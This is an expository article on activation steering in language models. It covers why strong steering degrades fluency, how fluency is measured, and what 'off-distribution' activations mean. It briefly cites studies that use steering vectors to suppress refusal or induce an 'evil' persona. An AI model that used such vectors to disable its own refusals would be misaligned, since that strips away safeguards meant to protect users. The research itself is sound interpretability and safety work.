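# Loss of fluency as a sign that an intervention has pushed a model's activations off-distribution

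## Changing a model's activations, and the fluency it can cost

A language model writes by doing arithmetic on long lists of numbers, called activations, and anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can change them mid-computation. Researchers do this mainly to control the model's behaviour or to learn how it works. Those who want control might make a chatbot less toxic, or more willing to refuse a dangerous request, without the expense of retraining it. Those studying how the model works change one quantity inside it and observe how the output changes. In both cases, a strong enough change tends to make the writing less fluent. Sentences become incoherent, words repeat, and eventually the output is no longer language.

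The usual explanation for lost fluency is that the intervention has pushed the activations outside the range the model normally produces, so later layers receive inputs that training didn't prepare them for. This explanation has led to a rule of thumb that garbled text means an unnatural internal state and good text means a natural one. These two claims need separate evidence.

### Activations, layers and the residual stream

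A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and after each one it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass every token through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, has 12 layers, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B has 28. At each layer, the model holds a vector of numbers for each token, called the activation. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) used two of Meta's Llama models, whose activations have 2,048 and 4,096 entries.

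A layer does not overwrite an activation. It computes something from it and adds the result, so the vector that travels up the stack is a running sum of everything the layers have contributed so far. Researchers call this sum the residual stream. Each layer contributes to it twice, in the arrangement that Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write out:

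h_mid = h + Attention(Norm(h))

h_next = h_mid + FeedForward(Norm(h_mid))

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward network processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model normalises the activation once more and multiplies it by a matrix to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. It then converts the scores into probabilities.

Norm stands for a normalisation layer, which rescales an activation to a standard size before the next component reads it. The common variant RMSNorm divides every entry by the entries' root mean square, then multiplies each by a learned constant. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean first. In both cases, doubling every number in an activation leaves the normalised version practically unchanged, so attention and the feed-forward network respond to an activation's direction and hardly at all to its length.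 Length still matters in the sum, because a contribution of a given size changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one.

### Building a steering vector and adding it

Suppose someone wants funnier answers. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, use five pairs of standing instructions, where one of each pair asks for jokes and the other for a plain, serious tone. They put 20 questions to the model under every instruction, which gives 200 responses, and record the activations at a chosen layer, averaged over the tokens of each response. The steering vector is the mean over the joking responses minus the mean over the serious ones:

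v = μ₊ − μ₋

Whatever the two sets share, such as the topics of the questions, largely cancels, and what remains should be the direction that separates humour from its absence. This is a difference-in-means vector. It rests on the hypothesis that models represent concepts as straight directions in the space of activations. To steer, one adds the vector while the model is running:

h' = h + m v

The number m is the steering strength. A negative m pushes away from the trait.

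Even a modest step along a sensibly chosen direction can produce an activation that the network never produces naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in a toy network with four-entry activations. Inputs of class A produce the activations [1, 0, 1, 0] and [0, 1, 1, 0], and inputs of class B produce [0, 0, 1, 0] and [0, 0, 1, 1]. The mean for A minus the mean for B is [0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5]. Adding this vector at strength 1 to the first class-B activation gives [0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5]. This doesn't resemble any of the four natural activations, none of which has a negative entry.

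Values of m can't be compared directly between papers. Izawa and colleagues leave the vector at its original length and use values of m up to 2.5. Taimeskhanov and colleagues use values up to 200. Others first scale v to length one, so m is the distance the activation moves. Luo and colleagues set strength relative to the average length of an activation, and report that the steering vector often has to be at least about as long as the activation. This is a large change, since adding a vector of equal length at right angles to the activation turns it by 45 degrees.

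Normalisation determines what happens at very large steering strengths. As m grows without limit, the term m v outweighs everything else in the sum, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the next-token scores converge to those of the normalised steering vector alone, so in the limit the prompt has no effect. At a strength of 200 along a "joy" direction, the most likely next tokens in their experiments included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter", which are on topic but don't form a fluent sentence.

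### One formula for three kinds of intervention

Steering vectors move a model's activations, and so does training that changes its weights, either directly or through a small inserted module. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts all of these interventions in a common form. A linear layer inside a transformer takes an input h and returns W h + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a vector of constants (the bias). Each intervention shifts that output by some amount Δh.

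| Intervention | Change to the layer | Shift in its output, Δh |
|---|---|---|
| Weight edit | W + m ΔW and b + m Δb | m(ΔW h + Δb) |
| LoRA adapter | W + m BA | m(BA h) |
| Steering vector | b + m Δb | m Δb |

In these formulas, h is the linear layer's input, and Δh is added to its output. When the layer writes to the residual stream, as the last matrix of the feed-forward network does, Δh is added directly to the stream, and the bottom row is the steering formula with Δb in place of v.

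LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves W frozen and instead trains two thin matrices, A and B. Matrix A reduces the input to a few numbers, and B expands them to full size. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, a full ΔW has about 16.8 million entries, a LoRA adapter that reduces the input to eight numbers has 65,536, and a steering vector has 4,096.

A steering vector shifts every activation by the same amount, whatever the token. Weight edits and adapters compute the shift from the input, so it can be large on one token and close to zero on the next. How far an adapter moves the activations is therefore a range of distances rather than a single one. Xu and colleagues still found similar behaviour in all three methods when they varied m. The model's tendency towards the target concept rose with m and then levelled off, while its ability to produce a coherent, valid answer was best near m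 = 0 and declined as m moved away from 0 in either direction.

### What strong steering does to a text

Izawa and colleagues print Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers to a question about how to recycle household items, with the "humorous" vector added at increasing strength. GPT-4.1-mini rated each answer from 0 to 100 for humour and, separately, for coherence (whether it makes sense as a reply).

| Strength m | Trait rating (humour) | Coherence rating | The answer |
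|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.9 | 78.3 | A jokey numbered list with usable advice |
| 1 | 91.2 | 45.6 | Film references crowd out the advice |
| 1.5 | 86.9 | 10.7 | Starts as a list, dissolves into "like" and "no" |
| 2 | 68.8 | 2.2 | Mostly "like" and "totally" |
| 2.5 | 55.9 | 0.3 | Almost nothing but "like", "just" and "you" |

The humour rating is high from the start because the instructions already asked for jokes, which left the vector little to add. Increasing the strength from 0 to 1 raised humour by about three points and lowered coherence by 33. Beyond 1, both scores fell, because a string of "like" is neither coherent nor funny. These scores are for single answers, and other vectors behave differently at the same nominal strength. At 2.5, the printed answer for a "passionate" persona still scored 18.8 for coherence, and the one for a defeatist persona scored 37.1.

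When fluency collapses, the model often gets stuck in a loop. Luo and colleagues quote an output, steered with a vector meant to evoke scientific testing, that repeats "the determination of the method for the determination of the method". *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared steering with ordinary prompting across five categories of behaviour and found lower mean coherence under steering (49.3) than under prompting (about 88).

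### Two inferences from fluency

Fluency is how well-formed and readable a text is, regardless of its content. If a model's text becomes garbled after an intervention, one might conclude that the intervention must have pushed the activations off-distribution, to values that are improbable for the unmodified model, or far from those it produces, on some stated set of inputs. One might likewise conclude from text that still reads well that the activations must have stayed natural.

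In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) test whether steering a random fraction of the tokens is enough. When they raised the steering strength beyond a certain point, repetition and perplexity (roughly, how unexpected a text is to a language model) climbed steeply, which they read as "indicating loss of on-manifold generation". On this view, natural activations lie near a region called the manifold. They then switched on three safeguards together. Perplexity fell from roughly 82 to 30 and repetition to about a third, and they took the improvement as a sign that the safeguards had kept generation on the manifold. But one of the three is a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of already-used tokens when the model chooses the next one. This makes text less repetitive without correcting the steered activation. Because the experiment switched all three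 safeguards on at once, it can't show how much of the gain was related to activations.

Other researchers are more careful. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) describes the loss of fluency as "possibly" caused by off-manifold activations.

Inferring off-distribution activations from lost fluency requires a different premise from inferring natural activations from preserved fluency. This is easy to miss because one causal explanation seems to support both. Luo and colleagues state that larger interventions push activations off the manifold, which degrades fluency. If that were always true, fluent text would prove that the activations were natural, since unnatural ones would have garbled it. Garbled text could still have another cause, so inferring off-distribution activations from it requires the premise that nothing else garbles text. People usually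 give the causal explanation when they see garbled text, even though it supports only the inference from fluent text.

There are reasons to doubt both premises. Taimeskhanov and colleagues show, in a simplified model, that steering at any strength makes predictions worse on average. At low strengths, the harm grows with the square of the strength, and its size depends on how unevenly the vector shifts the odds of different tokens. The intended change itself causes this harm, and the derivation makes no reference to whether an activation is natural.

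An activation can be far from natural without doing any damage. Grant and colleagues point out that if the next matrix W maps some vector u to zero, then W(h + u) = W h, so adding u to the activation h doesn't change that matrix's output, however long u is. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) proposes that later layers pull disturbed activations back towards natural ones. If that is right, an activation can be abnormal at the layer where someone intervened and close to normal by the time the model outputs a word.

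### Why control and explanation need different things

For a person controlling behaviour, fluency matters in itself, because a garbled answer is a failure whatever the activations were doing. If they wrongly infer from lost fluency that the activations are off-distribution, they mainly waste effort on pulling them back towards the natural range. Wrongly inferring from preserved fluency that the activations are natural is more dangerous, as the toy network shows. Adding the difference-in-means vector turns both class-B inputs into class A, as intended. For the input [0, 0, 1, 0], however, the switch comes entirely from an internal unit that stays at zero for all four natural activations. Grant and colleagues call such a route a hidden pathway. They then extend the network with a third possible answer, C, and a context value that favours it. Without the intervention, the context value never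 produces C while it is below 1, but with the intervention, anything above 0.75 is enough. A tester who tried only values below 0.75 would see correct behaviour every time, and the fault would appear later, in use.

Researchers studying mechanisms can tolerate clumsy text, but they need internal states that the model could have reached on its own, because they want to draw conclusions about how it works without intervention. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), for example, adds a difference-in-means vector at layer 40, uses greedy decoding to remove sampling randomness, and includes a zero-strength run as a control. These precautions establish that the vector caused the change in the output, but not that the steered activations resemble any that occur naturally.

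Grant and colleagues stress that how much this matters depends on the claim. Showing that adding v makes a model refuse doesn't require natural activations, but showing that the model itself uses v to decide when to refuse does. To test how wrong the second kind of claim can be, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models, designed the pathways to stay inactive on every test prompt, and then trained interventions to produce a desired answer. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", excluding the best-disguised type of pathway, the planted pathways supplied more than half of the decision in 81–100% of the successes. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, they found almost no reliance on abnormal unit activity of the kind their test can detect, but in unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of one intervention's successes on a grammar task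 depended on it.

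## How fluency is measured

Both inferences begin with a judgement about whether a text is fluent. A steering experiment can produce thousands of answers, so researchers mostly rely on automatic scores based on word probabilities, counts of repeated phrases, or ratings from another model. These scores can disagree about the same text, so readers need to know which one the researchers used to interpret a claim that fluency "held up".

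### Perplexity and its three uses

Perplexity combines into one number the probabilities that a language model gives to the tokens of a text. If the N tokens have probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + … + log p_N) / N)

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 to the four tokens of a text. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.83. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, the quantity that a language model's training minimises, so adding 0.1 to the loss raises the perplexity by about 10.5%, whatever its starting value.

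A fluency score depends on which model does the scoring and which text it scores. Papers on interventions differ in both, but often use the same name for the measure.

Some researchers have the altered model score human-written text. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, used 200 passages from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and divided the steered model's perplexity by the unsteered model's. A ratio near 1 means the steered model predicts ordinary prose about as well as the unsteered one. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) used a similar collection, WikiText-2, to test vectors meant to suppress lying. With a vector taken from activations at the last token of the prompt, perplexity rose from 5.23 to 13.85 as the steering strength went from 0.5 to 1.5. With a vector for the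 same behaviour taken from the response tokens, perplexity rose from 7.99 to 276. Random vectors left perplexity near the unsteered value.

Scoring the altered model's predictions on a fixed text tests whether it can still use context to predict the next word. This test can't detect repetitive loops, because the model never has to continue from its own mistakes. The score can also worsen when nothing is broken. For example, a model steered towards jokes should assign a lower probability to encyclopedia prose than it did before.

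A second approach is to have an unaltered model score the text that the altered model writes. Izawa and colleagues feed each steered answer back into the same model with steering switched off. Eshraghi and colleagues use GPT-2 as the scorer, and Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) use OLMo2-13B in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*. The scorer has to be unaltered because a model steered into repeating "like" would also give "like" a high probability when scoring its own text.

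This version measures the text the altered model writes, including mistakes that build up over a long answer. Perplexity rises sharply for strings of unrelated words, but it also rises for good writing to which the scorer assigns low probability. Macocco and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write about socks, and it described a sound as "like the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer". They found that fluent but original text like this tends to have higher perplexity than plain text.

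In the third use, researchers replace an unaltered model's activations at one layer with substitutes, such as a compressed reconstruction of the originals, and record how far the loss on an ordinary text rises. They calculate the loss as they do when a steered model scores human text. Any rise here counts as error because the substitutes are meant to work as the originals do, whereas a rise under steering reflects both damage and the intended change. A rise close to zero shows that the substitutes are good enough for predicting this text, though they may still differ from the originals in directions that the later layers ignore.

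### Why a loop can score well

Once a phrase has been repeated a few times, a language model assigns a high probability to further repetition. If the scorer assigns 0.9 to every token of a loop, the loop's perplexity is 1/0.9, or 1.11, far below the 2.83 of the earlier example. An answer that only partly collapses can also have a low perplexity. If an answer opens with 20 tokens of normal prose at a perplexity of 20 and then repeats itself for 180 tokens at a probability of 0.9 each, its overall perplexity is about 1.5.

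Pletenev (2026), in *Perturbation, Not Provenance*, steered small Llama and Qwen models towards qualities such as formality and measured the perplexity of the output under the unsteered model. On Qwen3-1.7B, moderate steering towards formal or complex language lowered perplexity to between 0.72 and 0.90 times its normal value, which Pletenev attributes to blander, more generic phrasing rather than to collapse. At a higher strength, the formality vector gave a ratio of 1.15, the limit Pletenev had set for usable text, yet one completion in ten was stuck in a loop. Loops lower average perplexity while other kinds of damage raise it, so a ratio near 1 can conceal both. Pletenev added a second test, which rejects a setting if more than 5% of its completions are empty or so repetitive that fewer than half of their four-word sequences are unique.

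Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, added emotion vectors to nine models and compared perplexity at a high strength with perplexity at a tenth of that strength. In the Llama and Qwen models, the text became incoherent and perplexity rose by a factor of 12 to 125. The two Gemma-3 models repeated words such as "contentment", and their perplexity fell to 0.6 and 0.3 times the low-strength value. A Gemma-2 model had the lowest ratio, 0.2, but Jeong classed its output as coherent. In these models, a large rise in perplexity was therefore a good sign of incoherent text, but a fall could accompany either repetition or coherent text.

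Macocco and colleagues directly compared perplexity with a judge model's fluency ratings. They took four language models, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions, and used prompting, fine-tuning and three kinds of steering to make them write about each of 60 concepts, such as carrots or golf. They included the unmodified models for comparison. They averaged both measures for each of the 48 combinations of model and method, and the rank correlation between the averages was 0.

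Perplexity can carry information about text quality even when the correlation between them is zero. If both very low and very high perplexity go with bad text, the correlation can miss the relationship because it measures only a steady rise or fall. Averaging over models and methods can also hide a clear trend within one model as the intervention gets stronger. Setting a range of acceptable values can exclude both extremes. *ContextBench* (2025), which tests methods of writing prompts that trigger something inside a model, makes some of its comparisons only among prompts with a loss between 3 and 9.

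Perplexity also has a weakness that comes from averaging. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) studies models that copy strings of zeros and ones. It proves that if a transformer of a common type copies one endless string correctly and with high confidence, then for every sufficiently long section of that string there is another string that the model copies wrongly with almost equally low perplexity. In the paper's experiments, one string was all zeros and the other was all zeros except for a 1 at the end. The model's error on the last digit adds a limited amount to the total loss, and dividing by the length makes that amount negligible. Similarly, one nonsensical word among several hundred in a steered answer will barely change the score.

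### Counting repetition

Since loops are what perplexity most easily misses, many researchers count repeated phrases as well. The unit is the n-gram, a run of n consecutive words or tokens; a run of two is a bigram. N-gram entropy measures how evenly a text is spread over different n-grams. If f(k) is the share of the text's n-grams that are of kind k, then

H = −Σ f(k) log₂ f(k)

The text "the cat the cat the cat" contains five bigrams, three of them "the cat" and two "cat the". Their shares are 0.6 and 0.4, so the entropy is 0.97 bits. If all five bigrams were different, each would have a share of 0.2 and the entropy would be 2.32 bits, the maximum for five bigrams. This maximum grows with length, so comparisons only make sense between texts of similar length.

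*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) brought this measure into research on editing facts in a model's weights. It defined fluency as the average of the entropies of two-word and three-word sequences. The unedited GPT-2 XL scored 626.6, which must be in hundredths of a bit, since 626 bits would require more different sequences than any text contains. One editing method lowered the score to 383.0. Another still averaged 586.6, although its sample output includes "medicine medicine medicine". Later work kept the measure, but *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025) gives three-word sequences twice as much weight as two-word sequences.

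Meng and colleagues also asked 15 volunteers to compare text from their editing method, ROME, with text from a restricted form of fine-tuning. The volunteers found ROME's text somewhat less fluent, although the two methods' entropies on GPT-2 XL were almost identical (621.9 and 621.4). *See the Unseen* (2024) objects that the entropy measure rewards varied vocabulary, which is "definitely not" fluency in the usual sense. For example, the formula gives a good sentence and a random list of words the same top score if they are equally long and neither repeats a bigram.

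Repetition rates are simpler but come in several versions. Eshraghi and colleagues report the fraction of n-grams that recur. *The Generative Gap Between Speculative Drafter and Continuous Diffusion Language Model* (2026) counts only occurrences after the first. In the cat example, each of the five bigrams has a duplicate, but only three repeat an earlier one, so the rate is 100% under the first definition and 60% under the second. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) uses cut-offs instead, including limits of 25% on repeated single words and 20% on repeated runs of four words.

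These counts can clearly identify a collapse under steering. *Model vs. User* (2026) steers models towards values such as security during a conversation. In one set of tests on a Qwen model, the repetition score rose from 0.09 to 0.74 and 0.69 in the two conditions where coherence collapsed, and stayed at its normal level in the other two. However, low repetition does not guarantee good text. In *The Generative Gap*, a simple baseline repeated only 0.03% of its four-token sequences in long texts, compared with 7.33% for a better model, but the baseline's output matched the reference text poorly.

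The simplest count in common use is the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. Macocco and colleagues print several continuations with the perplexity of each, and the ratios below are calculated from the text of those continuations.

| Continuation | Perplexity | Type-token ratio |
|---|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot, carrots are carrot…" | 4.29 | 0.17 |
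| Two plain sentences about the carrot as a root and a source of vitamin A | 5.15 | 0.58 |
| A fairy-tale opening about a young rabbit | 17.47 | 0.90 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 | 0.86 |

Perplexity ranks the loop as the best of the four texts and the well-formed question as the worst, while the type-token ratio ranks the loop last. Over the same 48 averages for which perplexity did not correlate with judged fluency, the type-token ratio had a correlation of 0.81. This is partly because of how the methods failed, since successful steering often made the models repeat the target word. Macocco and colleagues warn that the ratio may not be sensitive enough for future methods that do subtler damage. The ratio also falls as a text gets longer, because common words such as "the" are repeated.

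Compression can detect repetition without a choice of n. A program such as gzip shortens a file by replacing repeated passages with references to earlier ones, so repetitive text has a higher compression ratio (original size divided by compressed size). A hundred copies of "the cat " shrink from 800 bytes to a few dozen, whereas ordinary English of the same length shrinks only to around half. The method catches loops of a whole sentence or paragraph, which a count of short n-grams may understate. Its main weakness, shared with the other counts, is that it doesn't flag a random list of words, which is hard to compress.

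### Ratings from another model

Varied nonsense can pass every repetition test, and a grammatical answer to the wrong question can also pass a perplexity test. To catch such cases, researchers use a second language model as a judge, which scores the text according to written instructions called a rubric.

Macocco and colleagues used OLMo2-32B to rate the fluency of text as 0, 1 or 2. A 0 means the text is highly unnatural, for example incomprehensible or repetitive. A 1 means it has noticeable errors or awkward phrasing, and a 2 means it is almost perfect. Their rubric instructed OLMo2-32B to ignore whether the text is complete, relevant or informative.

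Izawa and colleagues used a different rubric for the 0-to-100 coherence ratings they took from GPT-4.1-mini. A score of 0 means that the text isn't valid English, and 50 means that it makes some sense but rambles. A score of 100 requires that the model clearly understood the question, with "no hallucinations or other signs of confusion". A well-written answer to a different question could therefore get full marks for fluency and a low mark for coherence. The scores have decimals because each is a weighted average of the whole numbers from 0 to 100 among the judge's 20 most likely next tokens, rather than the single number the judge would print.

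Trust in such ratings depends on how well they match human ones. Macocco and colleagues rated 1,200 continuations themselves, without knowing which method had produced each. For fluency, they gave the same score as the judge in 1,004 cases, differed by one point in 169 and by two in 15. The kappa was 0.62, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On a shared set of 30 examples, the human raters' average kappa with one another was 0.82 across all the measures. The judge was therefore useful, but it agreed with the raters less than a second person would have. Its agreement with people was slightly better when it gave its score before its explanation rather than after.

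Izawa and colleagues report a higher figure from an easier test. Three people chose the more coherent answer in each pair and agreed with the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, in 91.7% of cases. Every pair contained one answer that the judge had scored above 80 and one that it had scored between 10 and 30. The test shows that the judge can distinguish good answers from badly damaged ones, but it doesn't show whether a drop from 90 to 75 is real. People choosing a steering strength often have to decide based on differences of that size.

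During this human evaluation, Izawa and colleagues noticed that answers with low coherence often had whole words in capitals and few line breaks, especially for the passionate, humorous and sycophantic personas. They suggest that strong steering exaggerates the emotion of these personas, which leads to this formatting. If so, the judge may be partly penalizing an extreme form of the requested style.

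The coherence rubric causes a more serious problem when the trait is hallucination. Izawa and colleagues built one of their vectors to make the model invent facts with confidence. Invented facts raise the trait score, but the coherence rubric reserves its top score for answers without hallucinations. The scoring therefore builds in a trade-off between effect and coherence, even if the prose stays readable. Under the same rubric, a completely incorrect answer may still score 100 if it is coherent, so the judge has to decide whether a confident invention is a hallucination or a mistake. For this trait, a fall in the coherence score is weak evidence of lost fluency.

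### How the scores compare under steering

Izawa and colleagues compared these measures most directly, then tested whether steering only three attention heads would do less harm. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser" (defeatist). They tested each persona by asking the model 20 new questions under the same five pairs of instructions they had used to build the vector. This gave 200 samples per persona, and they averaged the results over five runs.

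They added each vector to the residual stream at a single layer, both to strengthen the trait and to weaken it. Coherence fell in both directions, but earlier and more steeply when they strengthened the trait. They also measured performance on two standard benchmarks, MMLU and IFEval, and the unsteered model's perplexity on the steered text. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on general knowledge. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.

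| Score | What happened as coherence fell |
|---|---|
| MMLU | Fell by at most 0.5% for every persona except hallucination |
| IFEval | Declined modestly, and only at higher strengths than coherence |
| Perplexity, Qwen | Worsened about equally in both directions, although coherence did not |
| Perplexity, Llama | Rose markedly when the trait was strengthened, roughly in line with coherence |

MMLU scores stayed level even at steering strengths where the model's answers had become incoherent. This is unsurprising because the model only has to pick a letter, which is too short an answer for repetitive loops to develop. A stable MMLU score shows that the steered model can still choose the right option, but not whether it can write a paragraph. IFEval requires longer answers, but an answer can meet a word limit or include a required phrase and still make little sense.

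The mismatch between perplexity and coherence is harder to interpret. Izawa and colleagues treat the judge's rating as the standard and conclude that perplexity fails to predict the loss of quality. In Qwen, loops may well have kept perplexity down, as they did in Pletenev's experiments. But the judge rated whether an answer made sense as a reply, and an answer can fail to do so even if each sentence is well formed. In that case, both measures could be accurate, because they measure different properties of the text. A fluency rating of the same answers, like the one Macocco and colleagues used, would help separate these explanations.

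## What it means for an activation to be off-distribution

The two inferences from fluency also depend on a judgement about the activations, and the terms for that judgement are less precise. Researchers describe steered activations as off-distribution, off-manifold, unnatural or unreachable, often as if these words meant the same thing. The words cover at least five different problems, and an intervention can cause one without the others.

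| Fault | What is wrong with the activation | A change that can cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachable | No prompt makes the unmodified model produce it | Adding almost any vector, however short |
| Improbable | Few or no natural activations are near it | A long step in a direction in which natural activations barely vary |
| Unusual length | It is much longer or shorter than natural activations | Doubling every entry |
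| Unnatural combination | Each entry has an ordinary value, but the values don't occur together | Taking some entries from one input and the rest from another |
| Out of context | It is natural for some prompt, but not at this point in this text | Swapping in a whole activation from another prompt |

### Activations that no prompt produces

By the strictest standard, an activation is natural only if some prompt makes the unmodified model produce exactly that vector. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that steered activations almost never meet this standard. A prompt is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so the possible prompts are countable, and finite if their length is limited. The activations that prompts can produce are therefore separate points that fill no volume in a continuous space with thousands of dimensions. A random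 step from one of these points has zero probability of landing on another.

Researchers compute steering vectors from the model's own activations, so the vectors aren't random and the proof needs more than counting. It builds on *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025), in which Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues show that two different prompts almost surely give different last-token activations. They treat the distance between the two activations as a function of the model's weights. For standard transformers this function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, and a real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Finding one setting of the weights where the activations differ is therefore enough to rule out the first case. Random initialisation avoids the zero-volume set with probability one, and gradient descent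 doesn't move a model onto it.

Mishra and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the distance between a steered activation and a natural one, first for random vectors and then for difference-in-means vectors. For difference-in-means vectors, they assume that no position holds the same token in all the prompts used to compute the vector. Chat prompts usually violate this assumption because they open with the same formatting tokens. The theorem also concerns exact equality between numbers of unlimited precision, whereas real models round. The experiments are more important because of these two gaps between the theorem and practice.

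Mishra and colleagues tested small chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using ten prompts for a vector that suppresses refusal and ten for one that induces an evil persona. They tried to recover a prompt from each set of activations with SipIt, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues. SipIt tries tokens from the vocabulary at the first position until one reproduces the given activation, keeps that token, and moves on to the next position. It recovered the prompts from unsteered activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token for every model and every prompt. When the researchers accepted the nearest token instead of requiring a match, they mostly got the original prompt back, even at high steering strengths, and the model answered that prompt normally.

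SipIt considers only prompts of the same length as the original, so the researchers also tried longer ones. They placed up to 64 harmful requests, each with a compliant answer, before the test request. With 32 or 64 examples, Llama-3.2-1B refused less often, as it does under steering, but its activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples. The examples didn't bring Qwen's or Gemma's activations closer either. The researchers also told the Llama model to copy a steered answer. It reproduced the text word for word, but the activations at those tokens differed from the steered ones. The same text can therefore accompany different activations, which limits how much anyone can infer about them from a fluency score.

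Being unreachable can't explain why some steered text is fluent and some is broken. In two of the three models, the evil vector at strength 2 produced what Mishra and colleagues call "garbage", so they used strength 1, which gave readable answers. The theorem applies equally to both strengths, and to a strength of 0.001. It doesn't give the distance between a steered activation and the nearest reachable one, which Mishra and colleagues leave for later work. An unreachable activation could still differ from a natural one by less than the model's rounding error.

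The result also depends on prompts being made of tokens. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that a layer which normalises its input, computes something from it and adds the result to the original input can produce every possible output, provided the input can be any sequence of vectors. Roughly, normalisation limits the size of what the layer adds, so the input can always make up the difference. GPT-style transformers consist of such layers. The gaps between reachable activations therefore come from the limited set of inputs, not from limits on what the layers can produce.

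### Distance from natural activations

Most claims about off-distribution activations concern distance or probability. They require a reference set of natural activations and a rule for comparing a new activation with it. The simplest rule is the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance from the reference mean, but this treats all directions alike, and natural activations vary much more in some directions than in others. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

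d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the activation, μ is the mean of the reference set, and Σ is its covariance matrix, which records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. If the entries vary independently, the formula divides each entry's shift by that entry's standard deviation and then combines the results as in ordinary Euclidean distance.

Suppose activations have two independent entries with standard deviations of 10 and 1. A point shifted 5 units from the mean along either axis is at a Euclidean distance of 5. Its Mahalanobis distance is 5/10, or 0.5, if the shift is along the first axis, which is unremarkable, but 5/1, or 5, if it is along the second, which is far outside the usual range.

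Classifying an activation as off-distribution requires a cut-off on the distance. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) uses the 95th percentile of the distances in its reference set, so one in twenty natural reference activations counts as out-of-distribution. It measures distance separately at each layer, and its reference activations come from prompts on which the model already shows the desired behaviour. The cut-off therefore tests whether a steered activation resembles those of a model behaving as desired, which is narrower than testing whether it resembles natural activations in general.

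Mahalanobis distance becomes less sensitive to a shift in any one direction as the number of dimensions grows. The average squared distance of a reference set from its own mean equals the number of dimensions, so a typical activation with 4,096 dimensions is at a distance of about 64. Shifting it by five standard deviations in one direction raises the distance to √(4,096 + 25), or about 64.2, which is easy to miss. Estimating a covariance matrix of this size also takes a great many samples.

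Vogels and colleagues therefore first apply principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the directions in which the data vary most. They expect these to include the steering direction if the behaviour accounts for most of the variation in their examples. If it doesn't, the measure can miss shifts along the steering direction. In the two-entry example, keeping only the first axis would reduce the score for the shift along the second from 5 to 0.

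Mahalanobis distance also assumes that natural activations form a single cloud around their mean. If they lie evenly around a ring of radius r instead, the variance along each axis is r²/2, so every natural activation has a distance of √2. The centre of the ring has a distance of 0, the lowest possible, although no natural activation is near it. An activation can therefore be close to the mean and still be improbable.

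Measures based on nearby activations avoid this mistake. Grant and colleagues use several, including kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on every natural activation and adds up their heights at the new one. Another measure fits a flat patch to a natural activation's nearest neighbours and measures the new activation's distance from it. At the centre of the ring, the density is low and the distance from every patch is r, so both measures correctly identify the centre as off-distribution. A density estimate still needs many samples. The flat patch extends indefinitely, so an activation far from the data can have a distance of zero if it lies in the patch's plane.

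Two further measures compare whole sets of activations. The Fréchet distance, in its usual form, uses only the means and covariances of the two sets:

F = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term measures how far apart the sets' centres are, and the second measures how much their spreads differ. The distance between two sets with the same mean and covariance is zero, even if one is a ring and the other a solid cloud.

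The Earth Mover's Distance is the smallest average distance that the activations in one set must move to turn it into the other. For sets of equal size, this means pairing each activation in one set with one in the other so that the average distance between pairs is as small as possible. If one set contains 0 and 4 and the other contains 1 and 9, pairing 0 with 1 and 4 with 9 gives an average of 3. The other pairing gives 6, so the distance is 3. Unlike the Fréchet distance, this measure depends on the full shape of both sets.

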